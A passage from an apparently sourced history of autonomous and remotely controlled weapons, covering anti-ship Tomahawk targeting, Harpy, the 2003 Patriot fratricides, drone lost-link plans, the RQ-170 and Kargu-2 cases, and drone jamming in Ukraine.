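At its speed of about 500 knots, the missile needed half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. In half an hour a warship at 30 knots travels 15 nautical miles, or 28 km. If nobody knows which way it is heading, it could be anywhere in a circle of that radius:

area = π × (speed × time)² = π × (27.8 km)² ≈ 2,400 square km

Because the time is squared, doubling the delay makes the area four times larger. The delay starts at the last sensor detection of the ship, which may be well before anyone fires.

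| Time since the last detection | Farthest a 30-knot ship could have gone | Area that could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 28 km | 2,400 square km |
| 1 hour | 56 km | 9,700 square km |
| 1½ hours | 83 km | 21,800 square km |
| 3½ hours | 194 km | 119,000 square km |

In the early 1970s, reports typically took several hours to get from a sensor to a ship that could shoot. According to Naval Gazing, the Navy's new system usually cut this to under an hour. With half an hour of flight time added to both delays, that reduction is roughly the difference between the last row and the one above it.

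The table gives the worst case. Knowing the ship's course makes the search area much smaller, and the circle for a ship at 15 knots is only a quarter the size. But the first report is never exact. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), Commander Cuccias, a former naval officer, imagined an enemy ship whose position was known only to within 100 miles, and added to that radius the distance the ship could have travelled since. Even a 10 km error at the start enlarges the half-hour circle from 2,400 to 4,500 square km.

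CIMSEC (2024), a forum for writing on naval affairs, argues that a warship's movement during a missile's flight usually makes little difference, except on very long flights such as a Tomahawk's, because one seeker can probably search at least 15 miles. If that is right, a navy gains more from faster reporting than from a faster missile, since most of the delay in a case like the 1½-hour one comes before launch.

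### The risk to neutral ships

A circle big enough to contain the target may also contain ships uninvolved in the war. If there is one merchant ship for every 1,000 square km of sea, the circle would contain two or three of them for a 30-minute-old report and about 22 for a 90-minute-old one.

Cuccias thought the Navy was avoiding this problem. Officers told him that other shipping shouldn't be there, or that they could find the enemy by intercepting its radar signals. But intercepting those signals wouldn't show them who else was nearby. He recalled the US Coast Guard cutter *Northland*, which was looking for survivors of a torpedoed convoy when it came within six miles of the battle against the German battleship *Bismarck*. British warships took it for a German escort and trained their guns on it, then identified it at the last moment. Cuccias proposed sending a remotely piloted aircraft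 to inspect the target before anyone launched a Tomahawk. He admitted that this would fail in a heavy storm or in a search area with 100 ships.

The US Congress's auditors had similar doubts before the missile entered service. GAO's 1981 report *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* called the Navy's ability to find and classify ships over the horizon seriously limited, and ship identification especially weak. The Navy was also testing that ability in structured conditions, without specific criteria for success.

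Planners could route the missile to make it less likely to encounter known merchant ships. The passive receiver was a second safeguard, since merchant ships don't carry Soviet military radars. But it helped only if the target was transmitting, and some reports say its designers had set it for a single radar found on the Soviet navy's two *Moskva*-class helicopter carriers. If so, the receiver protected neutral ships very well but could not identify nearly any other warship.

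In a simulation during the 1980s, the Navy's side fired 139 of the missiles. Of the 78 that hit a ship, 17 hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutrals. The Navy's goal was for 90% to hit the original target. A different mix of shipping would have changed these numbers, and the missile's defenders argued that even a poor hit rate would worry Soviet captains, who could be attacked at any time from beyond the horizon. Still, about one in ten hits was on a neutral ship, which is a high rate for a navy that may want to avoid a wider war.

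The Navy withdrew the anti-ship version in 1994 and converted the missiles to attack targets on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The later U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the withdrawal to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships hundreds of miles away, and to how far a fast ship could travel during the missile's flight. Naval Gazing adds that the end of the Cold War removed the need to fight the Soviet fleet. Neither source mentions an objection in principle to a missile that selects which ship to attack.

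The reporting network proved more useful than the missile. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition ships used it to find suspicious vessels, which sailors then boarded to inspect. For a new anti-ship Tomahawk, in development from 2017, the Navy chose to build on the Block IV model, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Block IV has a two-way satellite link, so operators can send it a new target in flight as long as the link works.

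### Harpy and the radar signal

Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), attacks air defence radars. It is a loitering munition, meaning that it circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. IAI (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and says that several air forces operate it. Palladyne AI, an American company that advertises the weapon, says it can fly missions of up to nine hours, even where satellite navigation doesn't work. A crew can launch several together to cover an area without overlapping, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*. Much of this is sales material, but there is little doubt that a person chooses the area and the kind of target, and the munition selects the particular radar. That makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definitions.

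A radar's transmission is among the best signatures for a weapon to search for. A radar must transmit to work, and each type uses certain frequencies and sends pulses of a certain length and spacing. A receiver can measure these and compare them with a stored list. Darkness, cloud and camouflage paint do not affect the signal's frequency or pulse pattern. The munition can also detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect an aircraft, because the munition receives the pulse directly while the radar relies on a faint echo.

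A truck is much harder for a weapon to identify than a radar. Its appearance changes with the angle, light, mud and damage, and a farmer may own the same model as the army. Image recognition software makes mistakes that would not occur when matching a radar's pulses to a list of measurements.

The radar signal Harpy detects is also current, whereas a Tomahawk crew might be working from an hour-old report. If the radar's operators switch it off, the munition can keep circling in case they switch it back on. While the radar is off, the air defence cannot use it, which is much of what the attacker wanted.

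The signal shows only that a certain type of radar is transmitting from a certain direction. It does not show who is standing beside the radar, whether there is a school next door, or whether the crew is trying to surrender. It may not even show whose radar it is, since countries export the same models widely and armies capture them from each other.

A commander can deal with part of this problem by drawing the search area around enemy positions far from any houses. But that judgement can go out of date, just as a ship's reported position does. If a column of refugees stops beside the radar in the eighth hour of a nine-hour mission, the radar's pulses don't change, so the weapon can't detect that the refugees are there.

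IAI later built the Mini Harpy, which carries a camera as well as a radar receiver. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the company as saying that operators keep control up to the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. An operator can therefore use the camera to check for the refugees, provided the link works. But the camera also lets the munition attack things that have no radar signal to identify them. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of "both stationary and moving targets of all types", whether or not they transmit.

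### The Patriot battery and Tornado ZG710

Weapons that home on radar signals can kill the people who operate the radars. In March 2003 an American crew trying to defend itself against such a weapon killed two British airmen.

Patriot is an American air defence system whose batteries each have a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq, the job of Patriot crews was to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the crews had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

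The fullest public account of the incident is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). At 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), ZG710, the second of a pair of Tornado strike aircraft, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot battery was tracking it, and the symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

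The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no answer. The battery crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British board of inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning largely on its own. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States. Its only contact with battalion headquarters and other units was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The crew had no data feed showing them the wider air picture. The board thought such a feed would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF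 reply.

Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted IFF code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board suspected that the missing links had also made these codes harder to obtain, and counted this as a contributory factor. It concluded that the Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If that failure disabled the whole set, the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft.

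The computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the absence of an IFF reply, so the failed IFF check was not independent evidence that the computer's classification was right.

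Once the computer had classified the track, the self-defence rules let the crew fire without asking anyone. The board found that these rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

The immediate cause was the Patriot missile. The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them:

- the classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles;
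- the rules of engagement for them;
- Patriot firing doctrine and crew training;
- the battery's operation on its own;
- its IFF procedures;
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF;
- aircraft routes and airspace control, which took no account of where the Patriot batteries were;
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause. The American announcement put more weight on the aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board also said the crew had complied with the rules, which is why so many of the factors it identified concern what others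 had written or arranged before that night.

### Contact, time and trust in the machine

The crew faced three separate difficulties: they had poor communications links, they had a minute to act, and the Army had trained them to believe the screen.

Better contact would probably have helped this crew, but perhaps less than the British report implies, because the missing equipment would have connected them to a poor network. The Defense Science Board found that even the big American air defence systems did not routinely exchange and match their tracks, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

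The crew was short of time because of the threat. A minute leaves little time to call headquarters through another unit's radio and get an answer, but a shared air picture is already on the screen when the minute starts. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and killed the crew while they waited.

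The crew trusted the machine as a matter of policy. Hawley (2007) reviewed Patriot's history for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that the system's software misclassified tracks, but this never properly reached the people who trained the crews. The prevailing culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. An Army inquiry also criticised the training for relying on rote drills. The British board thought the training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

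Such trust would have made sense in a mass missile attack, which Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had identified every real missile and misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would still have produced about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings. Almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. US Patriot units actually made 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft.

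The second of those losses shows that operators can misplace their trust in a weapon even when communications work. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The order got through, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

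Hawley is not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control and oversight of the system.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, reacted more drastically, barring them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given. The new rule also made a battery's defence depend entirely on its link to higher command, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had been waiting for its communications equipment to arrive. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the rule was never tested against one.

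## Remote control by satellite and plans for a lost link, 2001 to 2021

After the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the joint command running the air war made every Patriot shot depend on a link to higher command. The US Air Force's armed drones already depended on a link as well. The Predator, a slow propeller-driven aircraft, began firing missiles in combat over Afghanistan in 2001, and the larger Reaper joined it later in the decade. A pilot flew each one by satellite while a second crew member worked its cameras and weapons. People made every decision about an attack as long as the link held. If it failed, the aircraft was supposed to follow a plan loaded in advance, which covered only how it should fly.

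### A crew on another continent

The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations. A crew at an airfield near the war launches and lands the aircraft, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* lists the main benefits as fewer people in the war zone and simpler command, with control of the flights in one place. SatNews (2009) reported that the Air Force wanted to keep 50 drones in the air at once by the start of 2011, up from 34, with a three-person team in the United States for each.

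A Predator could stay in the air for most of a day, so its crew could watch a house for hours and consult a commander or a lawyer before attacking. Its Hellfire missiles homed on a laser spot that the crew held on the target. If a child walked into view after launch, the crew could sometimes steer the missile into empty ground by moving the spot.

Remote control by satellite assumed an enemy who could neither cut the link nor shoot down a slow aircraft, and the Taliban and the Islamic State had little ability to do either. A drone's satellite antenna also points upward and picks up little from below, so a jammer on the ground loses much of the advantage of being close. Drones would have been more vulnerable to a stronger enemy. Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, mentions reports of short fights that American drones lost to crewed enemy fighters.

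### Why a local crew landed the aircraft

The satellite link was too slow for landing. Major Craig Babbitt, who commanded a Predator squadron in Southwest Asia, called a six-second delay the only reason that crews in the United States did not fly the whole mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*. SatNews reports a two-second delay. Thirtyacre puts the delay at between a quarter of a second and one second each way, or up to two seconds for the round trip, which agrees with SatNews at the upper end. Babbitt's figure is hard to reconcile with the others, but even in two seconds an aircraft approaching a runway at 130 km/h covers 72 metres.

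The Predator is light, and crosswinds push it about, as a pilot explains in McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator*. If a gust drops the left wing and the link has a one-second delay each way, the pilot sees the tilt a second late and the correction takes another second to arrive. By then the wing may have come up by itself, in which case the correction tips the aircraft to the right, and the pilot sees that late too. The aircraft has room to recover from a few of these swings at 3,000 metres, but not at three metres.

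Local crews avoided the problem by using a direct radio link. An Air Force document published by the Federation of American Scientists gives that link a range of about 100 nautical miles. Babbitt's pilots handed control to the crew in Nevada after only 25 miles.

The Air Force later automated take-off and landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* describes how this removes the need for a local crew. A pilot thousands of kilometres away still decides when to land, but no longer has to correct for each gust.

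### Experiments on delay

Researchers had studied this problem long before armed drones. In the early 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people grasp a small block with a remote-controlled arm, under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. People could still do it. In further experiments, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the same method without being told to. They made a short movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then moved again. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait", and could predict how long a task would take from trials without any delay. In simplified form:

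time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

If the delay is 3.2 seconds and the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds, a ten-second task that needs five waits takes 27 seconds, but the operator still picks up the block.

This method works because the block stays where it is while the operator waits. *ExtremControl* (2026) tested a human-shaped robot that copies its operator's movements, on tasks that allow waiting and tasks that don't. As the delay rose from about 50 to 200 milliseconds, the time to stack cubes rose only modestly, from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds, but the share of table tennis balls the operator returned fell from 80% to 20%. These percentages are rough because there were only ten trials per task, but the gap between the two tasks is too wide to be due to chance alone.

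Driving falls in between, because the operator can slow down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated wheeled robot along a route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could, with delays of 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* reports that speed and accuracy both first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The drivers' brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests they were working harder before their driving suffered. They practised only without delay, so experienced operators might do better.

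Reducing the delay even further may not be worthwhile. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), people moving a simulated robot arm overshot, waited and reversed when the delay was long, but reducing it below about 100 milliseconds helped them little.

Thirtyacre ran the test closest to combat. Twenty-nine experienced fighter pilots flew 348 simulated dogfights with round-trip delays from zero to 1.25 seconds. A score of 1 meant the pilot was directly behind the enemy, and −1 meant the enemy was directly behind the pilot. A delay of a quarter of a second made no significant difference. At 1.25 seconds, the average score was 0.41 lower in fights that began at high speed and 0.47 lower in those that began at low speed. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground. The pilots had a better aircraft than their opponent, which kept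 many of them ahead despite the delay. Thirtyacre thinks a pilot in an evenly matched aircraft would probably lose.

### Which tasks move to the machine

Delay matters when the situation changes faster than a person can see it and respond, such as when holding the wings level, controlling speed, touching down or following a moving target. Thirtyacre recommends automating the drone's airspeed and giving the pilot a display that predicts where the aircraft will be when a command reaches it. Researchers in Ferrell and Sheridan's field similarly let the operator start and supervise short automatic programs at the machine's end.

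People can keep control of decisions that allow a few seconds' thought, such as whether a building is a barracks or whether to attack it. They can also call off an attack, but only if enough time remains. If the signal's round trip takes two seconds and the operator needs one second to react, the operator can't call off a strike in response to anything that happens in the last three seconds of the missile's flight. The same delay limits an operator's ability to defend a drone against an incoming missile, which is an argument for automatic self-defence.

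Control can pass between a remote human and an onboard AI model during a task. Zhang, Liu and Li (2026), in *TEAR*, built software that does this for a robot arm. The arm had to put toy ducks on a plate while the researchers worsened and restored the link about every eight seconds, sometimes blocking all commands.

| Who controlled the real arm | Successes in 10 trials | Average time when successful |
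|---|---|---|
| Human only | 10 | 28 seconds |
| Onboard model only | 5 | 60 seconds |
| Software switching between them | 9 | 64 seconds |

With switching, the human was in control only 27% of the time. But the human alone did best, even though the link sometimes carried nothing. When commands stopped, the arm held its last position, which an aeroplane in flight cannot do, so the operator could presumably wait for the link to come back, much as Ferrell's subjects had.

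Zhang and colleagues also examined the moments just before expert operators switched control. Delay and lost commands had clearly risen before the operators handed over to the model, but none of the visual signs that the software monitored had changed significantly before they took control back. Software can measure a bad link fairly easily, but recognising that the machine is failing at its task is much harder. In a separate simulation test, the software predicted only two of the experts' seven switches, and in the real trials supervisors had to switch by hand four times.

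### A lost-link plan, step by step

The large drones of this period had a simpler arrangement. Someone wrote a flight plan in advance, and the aircraft switched to it when contact failed. A typical plan has five steps:

1. Timer: the aircraft counts the seconds since its last valid command. If the limit is too short, every flicker in the signal sends it home. If it is too long, the aircraft flies on with nobody in control.
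2. Climb: it rises to a set height to clear hills and regain a direct line to the ground station. From 1,000 metres that line reaches a 10-metre mast about 124 kilometres away, and from 3,000 metres about 207. This does little for a satellite link.
3. Route: it follows waypoints, positions entered in advance, that keep it away from towns and other aircraft.
4. Loiter point: it circles at a chosen place while the operators try to restore contact.
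5. Ending: when a second timer or the fuel runs out, it lands, crashes in a place the planner chose, or destroys itself.

Warwick, an aviation journalist, described a plan much like this for a Predator B that the US border agency flew over Arizona in 2006. The drone was supposed to fly through emergency waypoints to a safe area nearer its base, try to regain contact for 30 minutes, and then come down in a predetermined place. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an aircraft lost in 2017 states that the pilot entered the emergency mission on the Air Force's own Predators.

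Like the conditions-based authority a commander gives to a cut-off base, a lost-link plan takes effect when contact ends and lapses when it returns. But it gives the aircraft much less freedom because it lists actions without stating their purpose. If the landing place is full of people, an officer would look for another one, while an aircraft following waypoints would not. The plan gives the aircraft authority over its route but not over targets, so a bad plan usually results in the loss of the aircraft or a crash onto people below.

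The Arizona drone never reached its planned landing place. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that a control console froze and the pilot switched to a second one without using the checklist, which accidentally shut off the fuel and stopped the engine. To save its battery, the aircraft then turned off its satellite link and its transponder, the device that reports its identity and height to air traffic control. The lost-link plan assumed that only the radio had failed, but this aircraft was gliding without power. It crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody.

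Drones that lost contact had previously flown back to base, so the air traffic supervisor expected to hear of a landing about 45 minutes later. But the border agency had changed the route without telling the controllers, who did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours. A drone on a preset route depends much more on others knowing that route than a piloted aircraft does, because a pilot who loses radio contact can still look out for other aircraft.

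Sometimes an aircraft that loses its link does not start its emergency plan. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports that a Predator flying from Turkey lost its satellite link in August 2017 and never attempted its emergency mission. Two weeks later, another crew lost contact with a Predator within a minute of taking over, 16 hours into its mission. Radar operators and a fighter searched its emergency route but did not find it. Nobody had found the wreckage when the inquiry ended a year later, and investigators could not determine why the link failed.

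Plans for a lost link also need to cover its return. In a later Reaper accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, the command link failed just as the aircraft touched down, and the aircraft automatically took off again. The crew did not follow the procedure for this situation or check their throttle and pitch settings. When the link came back, those settings apparently took effect again. The aircraft slowed, stalled within four seconds and hit the runway.

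### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, at Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal, the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. A Navy spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, said a program should have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says instead that it should have circled.

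Instead, the helicopter flew 23 miles to the north and northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes the Navy as saying it was still about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy found a software fault that had let the helicopter ignore its programmed procedure, and restricted further flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action and the software error together caused the incident.

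The plan was reasonable, and nobody could have found the fault by reading it. It is also hard to learn from experience whether to trust this sort of software, because it runs only when the link fails and crews try to keep the link working. The Navy recovered the helicopter because another radio could still reach it, but an enemy's jamming might have prevented that. The last resort is to destroy the aircraft from outside. Engadget notes that the Air Force had to bring down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan in September 2009.

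### The RQ-170 in Iran

An enemy, as well as a malfunction, could cause a drone to be lost through its fallback plan. In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone that flew from Afghanistan. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer claimed that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communications and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its home base.

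Deceiving a receiver in this way is called spoofing. The attacker transmits imitation satellite signals, slightly stronger than the real ones, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. Jamming the control link first would stop the operators from correcting the course and trigger the lost-link plan, which relies on the satellite position. By controlling that position, the attacker could then choose where the aircraft goes.

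Western military experts told the Monitor that this was plausible, and a former US Navy specialist said that even military GPS was vulnerable. But military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous" and denied that any Iranian weapon or technology had brought the drone down. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) objected that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure did not include landing by itself at its home base. If so, a false position could have drawn the aircraft off course but would not have made it land.

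Lawfare, an American website on national security law, also doubted the story. The United States has never confirmed whether the drone malfunctioned or Iran brought it down, according to The Iran Primer's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*. Official denials and anonymous boasts are both weak evidence in a case this embarrassing. The Aviationist's objection is the best reason to doubt the full account, though Iran may have jammed the link or disturbed the navigation without controlling the landing.

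Whoever is right, an enemy can easily cause a loss of contact, so anyone writing a lost-link plan should assume that an enemy may have caused it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

By 2020, jamming had become part of Libya's civil war. Turkey supported the government in Tripoli against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, reported that a Turkish jamming system called Koral had neutralised Haftar's armed drones and small reconnaissance drones.

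The Panel also described a weapon that could attack without a control link, the Kargu-2, which carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. The Panel wrote that during the government's offensive that spring, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

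That passage does not establish that an AI weapon hunted people on its own, although it became famous as a possible first case. The Panel names no specific Kargu-2 strike, date, place or victim. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and the same sentence also lists "other loitering munitions". It says the weapons "remotely engaged" their targets, which sounds more like an operator at a screen. The sentence about data connectivity has no footnote. The Panel was appointed to investigate embargo violations, and in its list of them it holds Turkey responsible for supplying the Kargu-2.

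Some analysts read the passage literally and concluded that Kargu-2s had probably selected and attacked fighters without an operator. Sceptics replied that the Panel had described what the weapon could do, perhaps from the manufacturer's advertising, and had not shown that it did so in any attack.

Much of the argument is about what "find" means. The drone could have found a truck that an operator had already marked, or searched the road for anything that looked like a truck or a fighter. Neither method needs a data link during the attack, so the Panel's wording fits both.

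The Panel's list of arms in Libya also includes a Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars by itself, so even in the second version the Kargu-2 would not have been the first weapon to search for targets by itself. Selecting vehicles or people from a camera image would have been new, and such an image is a much less reliable signature than a radar's pulses. To show that this happened, investigators would need the settings loaded into a particular Kargu-2 or the testimony of the crew that launched it.

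## Jamming in Ukraine and drones that finish a chosen strike, 2022 to 2024

The UN Panel could not show that any drone in Libya had attacked without a link to its operator. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, drone pilots there lost their links every day, and both armies looked for ways to hit targets anyway. Most of the methods they used kept the pilot in contact for longer. Terminal guidance instead let a drone finish its attack after losing contact, once the pilot had marked the target.

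### Losses to jamming

Jamming was patchy at first. Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, recalls in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* that his unit met very little of it near Donetsk in late 2022. One of the unit's Mavics, small commercial camera drones made in China, survived six months of scouting and dropping munitions. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole in the south, where it lost three Mavics within two weeks and a larger drone crashed. Later, near Bakhmut, drones often did not survive their first flight.

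Aviation Week's *Ukrainian Conflict Holds Lessons On Dispersal, Munitions* reports a finding by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research institute, that Ukraine lost up to 90% of its drones in the first months of the war. Multirotor drones lasted about three flights on average, and fixed-wing drones about six.

RUSI also published the best-known figure for Ukrainian losses, about 10,000 drones a month, in *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, May 2023), a study of Russian tactics. The figure covers all Ukrainian drone losses, and Watling and Reynolds wrote only that Russian interference with satellite navigation was "contributing" to them. Their evidence was three sets of interviews, one with an officer of the Ukrainian General Staff. They did not divide the total by cause or type of drone, and they described their study as reportage from field notes. The figure is plausible,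 since it works out at one drone a day for every 3.6 km of a 1,200 km front.

Other writers soon treated RUSI's estimate of 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost per month as a measure of jamming. Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is losing 10,000 drones per month* attributed all the losses to Russian electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons. Kirichenko (2024), in *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, repeated the estimate a year and a half after RUSI published it, giving its date but no cause for the losses. By then Ukraine was building nearly two million drones a year, and most of its attack drones were designed to destroy themselves when they struck. A count of lost drones therefore meant little, because it would include those that had hit their targets.

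Watling and Reynolds found that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 km of front, usually about 7 km behind the line, which would mean about 120 in all. Ukrainian forces thought that each Russian infantry platoon also had some anti-drone equipment, usually including directional jammers. The crews of the larger systems jammed aggressively and made little effort to avoid disrupting their own side.

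### How often pilots hit their targets

For attack drones, the share of flights that hit is a better measure than the number lost. In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a technology accelerator set up by the Ukrainian government, gave Reuters hit rates for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which Kyiv Post published, and said they were falling steadily. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, gives lower rates based on its interviews with operators at the front.

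| Source | Date | Flights covered | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk, in Kyiv Post | July 2024 | Most FPV units | 30–50% |
| Makarchuk, in Kyiv Post | July 2024 | New pilots | As low as 10% |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | Most missions by small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Jajcay | 2024–25 | One team, drones that took off | 43% |
| Jajcay | 2024–25 | The same team, including missions it declined | 20–30% |

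These rates are out of date, because both sides have since changed their drones and jammers. They also differ between sources, with Makarchuk's figure for most units the same as CSIS's figure for experts. Part of the difference may come from what each source counted. Jajcay's rate falls by about half once it includes requests that the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference. Other weapons had also already hit most of that team's targets, which probably made them easier to hit.

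In Jajcay's figures, enemy jamming ended 31% of flights, and the other 69% produced all the hits. If the jammed drones would otherwise have done as well as the rest, the team would have hit with 62% of its flights (43 ÷ 69) instead of 43%. By this rough estimate, jamming prevented about a third of its potential hits, not counting missions the team never launched. Other units may have fared worse. *Forbes* (2025), a Euromaidan Press summary of an article in that magazine, says that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached their targets.

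### Changing frequencies and adding relays

The cheapest response was to move to a frequency the enemy was not jamming. Shutyi saw the effect of this on jamming. In early 2024, a single module covering the band around 900 MHz would protect a vehicle from Russian FPV drones, and drivers described drones dropping in front of their pickups. By spring, the drones were using frequencies from 750 to 1,050 MHz. Shutyi's company needed four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn. Infantry could barely carry seven modules, which at 50 watts each needed more electricity than a pickup's generator could supply.

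A drone with fixed frequencies could not switch to another when jammed. The American company Skydio designed its X2 camera drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where jamming was rare. The X2 performed badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that could resist jamming.

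Changing frequencies during a flight is harder to counter than changing them between flights, but Kirichenko says software can sometimes predict the pattern and jam the signal. Frequencies were also scarce. Up to a dozen teams near Jajcay's shared a handful of channels, and a crew sometimes waited half an hour for one. During the battle for Avdiivka, some pilots avoided the jammers by flying their drones more than 8 km around the battlefield and approaching the target from another side.

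A relay is a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the attacking drone and passes signals on. It can send commands over a hill or building that blocks the direct path, and from closer to the attacking drone. If the pilot sends commands at 1 watt from 10 km away, the signal from a 10-watt jammer 1 km from the drone arrives 1,000 times stronger than the commands. If a relay 2 km from the drone repeats the commands at 1 watt, the jamming is 40 times stronger. That may still be too much for a simple receiver, though one that hops between frequencies might work. The relay has to stay in the air and keep its own link to the pilot, and CSIS found that relays were not always available or reliable.

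### Fibre-optic cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming altogether, because their commands and video travel as light through a thin glass cable. Armies have steered missiles through wires for decades. Russia began using fibre-optic drones in 2024, and Shutyi says ordinary jamming began to fail at the end of that year. During Russia's operations in its own Kursk region that winter, these drones overwhelmed Ukrainian supply routes, and the Ukrainians had nothing to counter them with.

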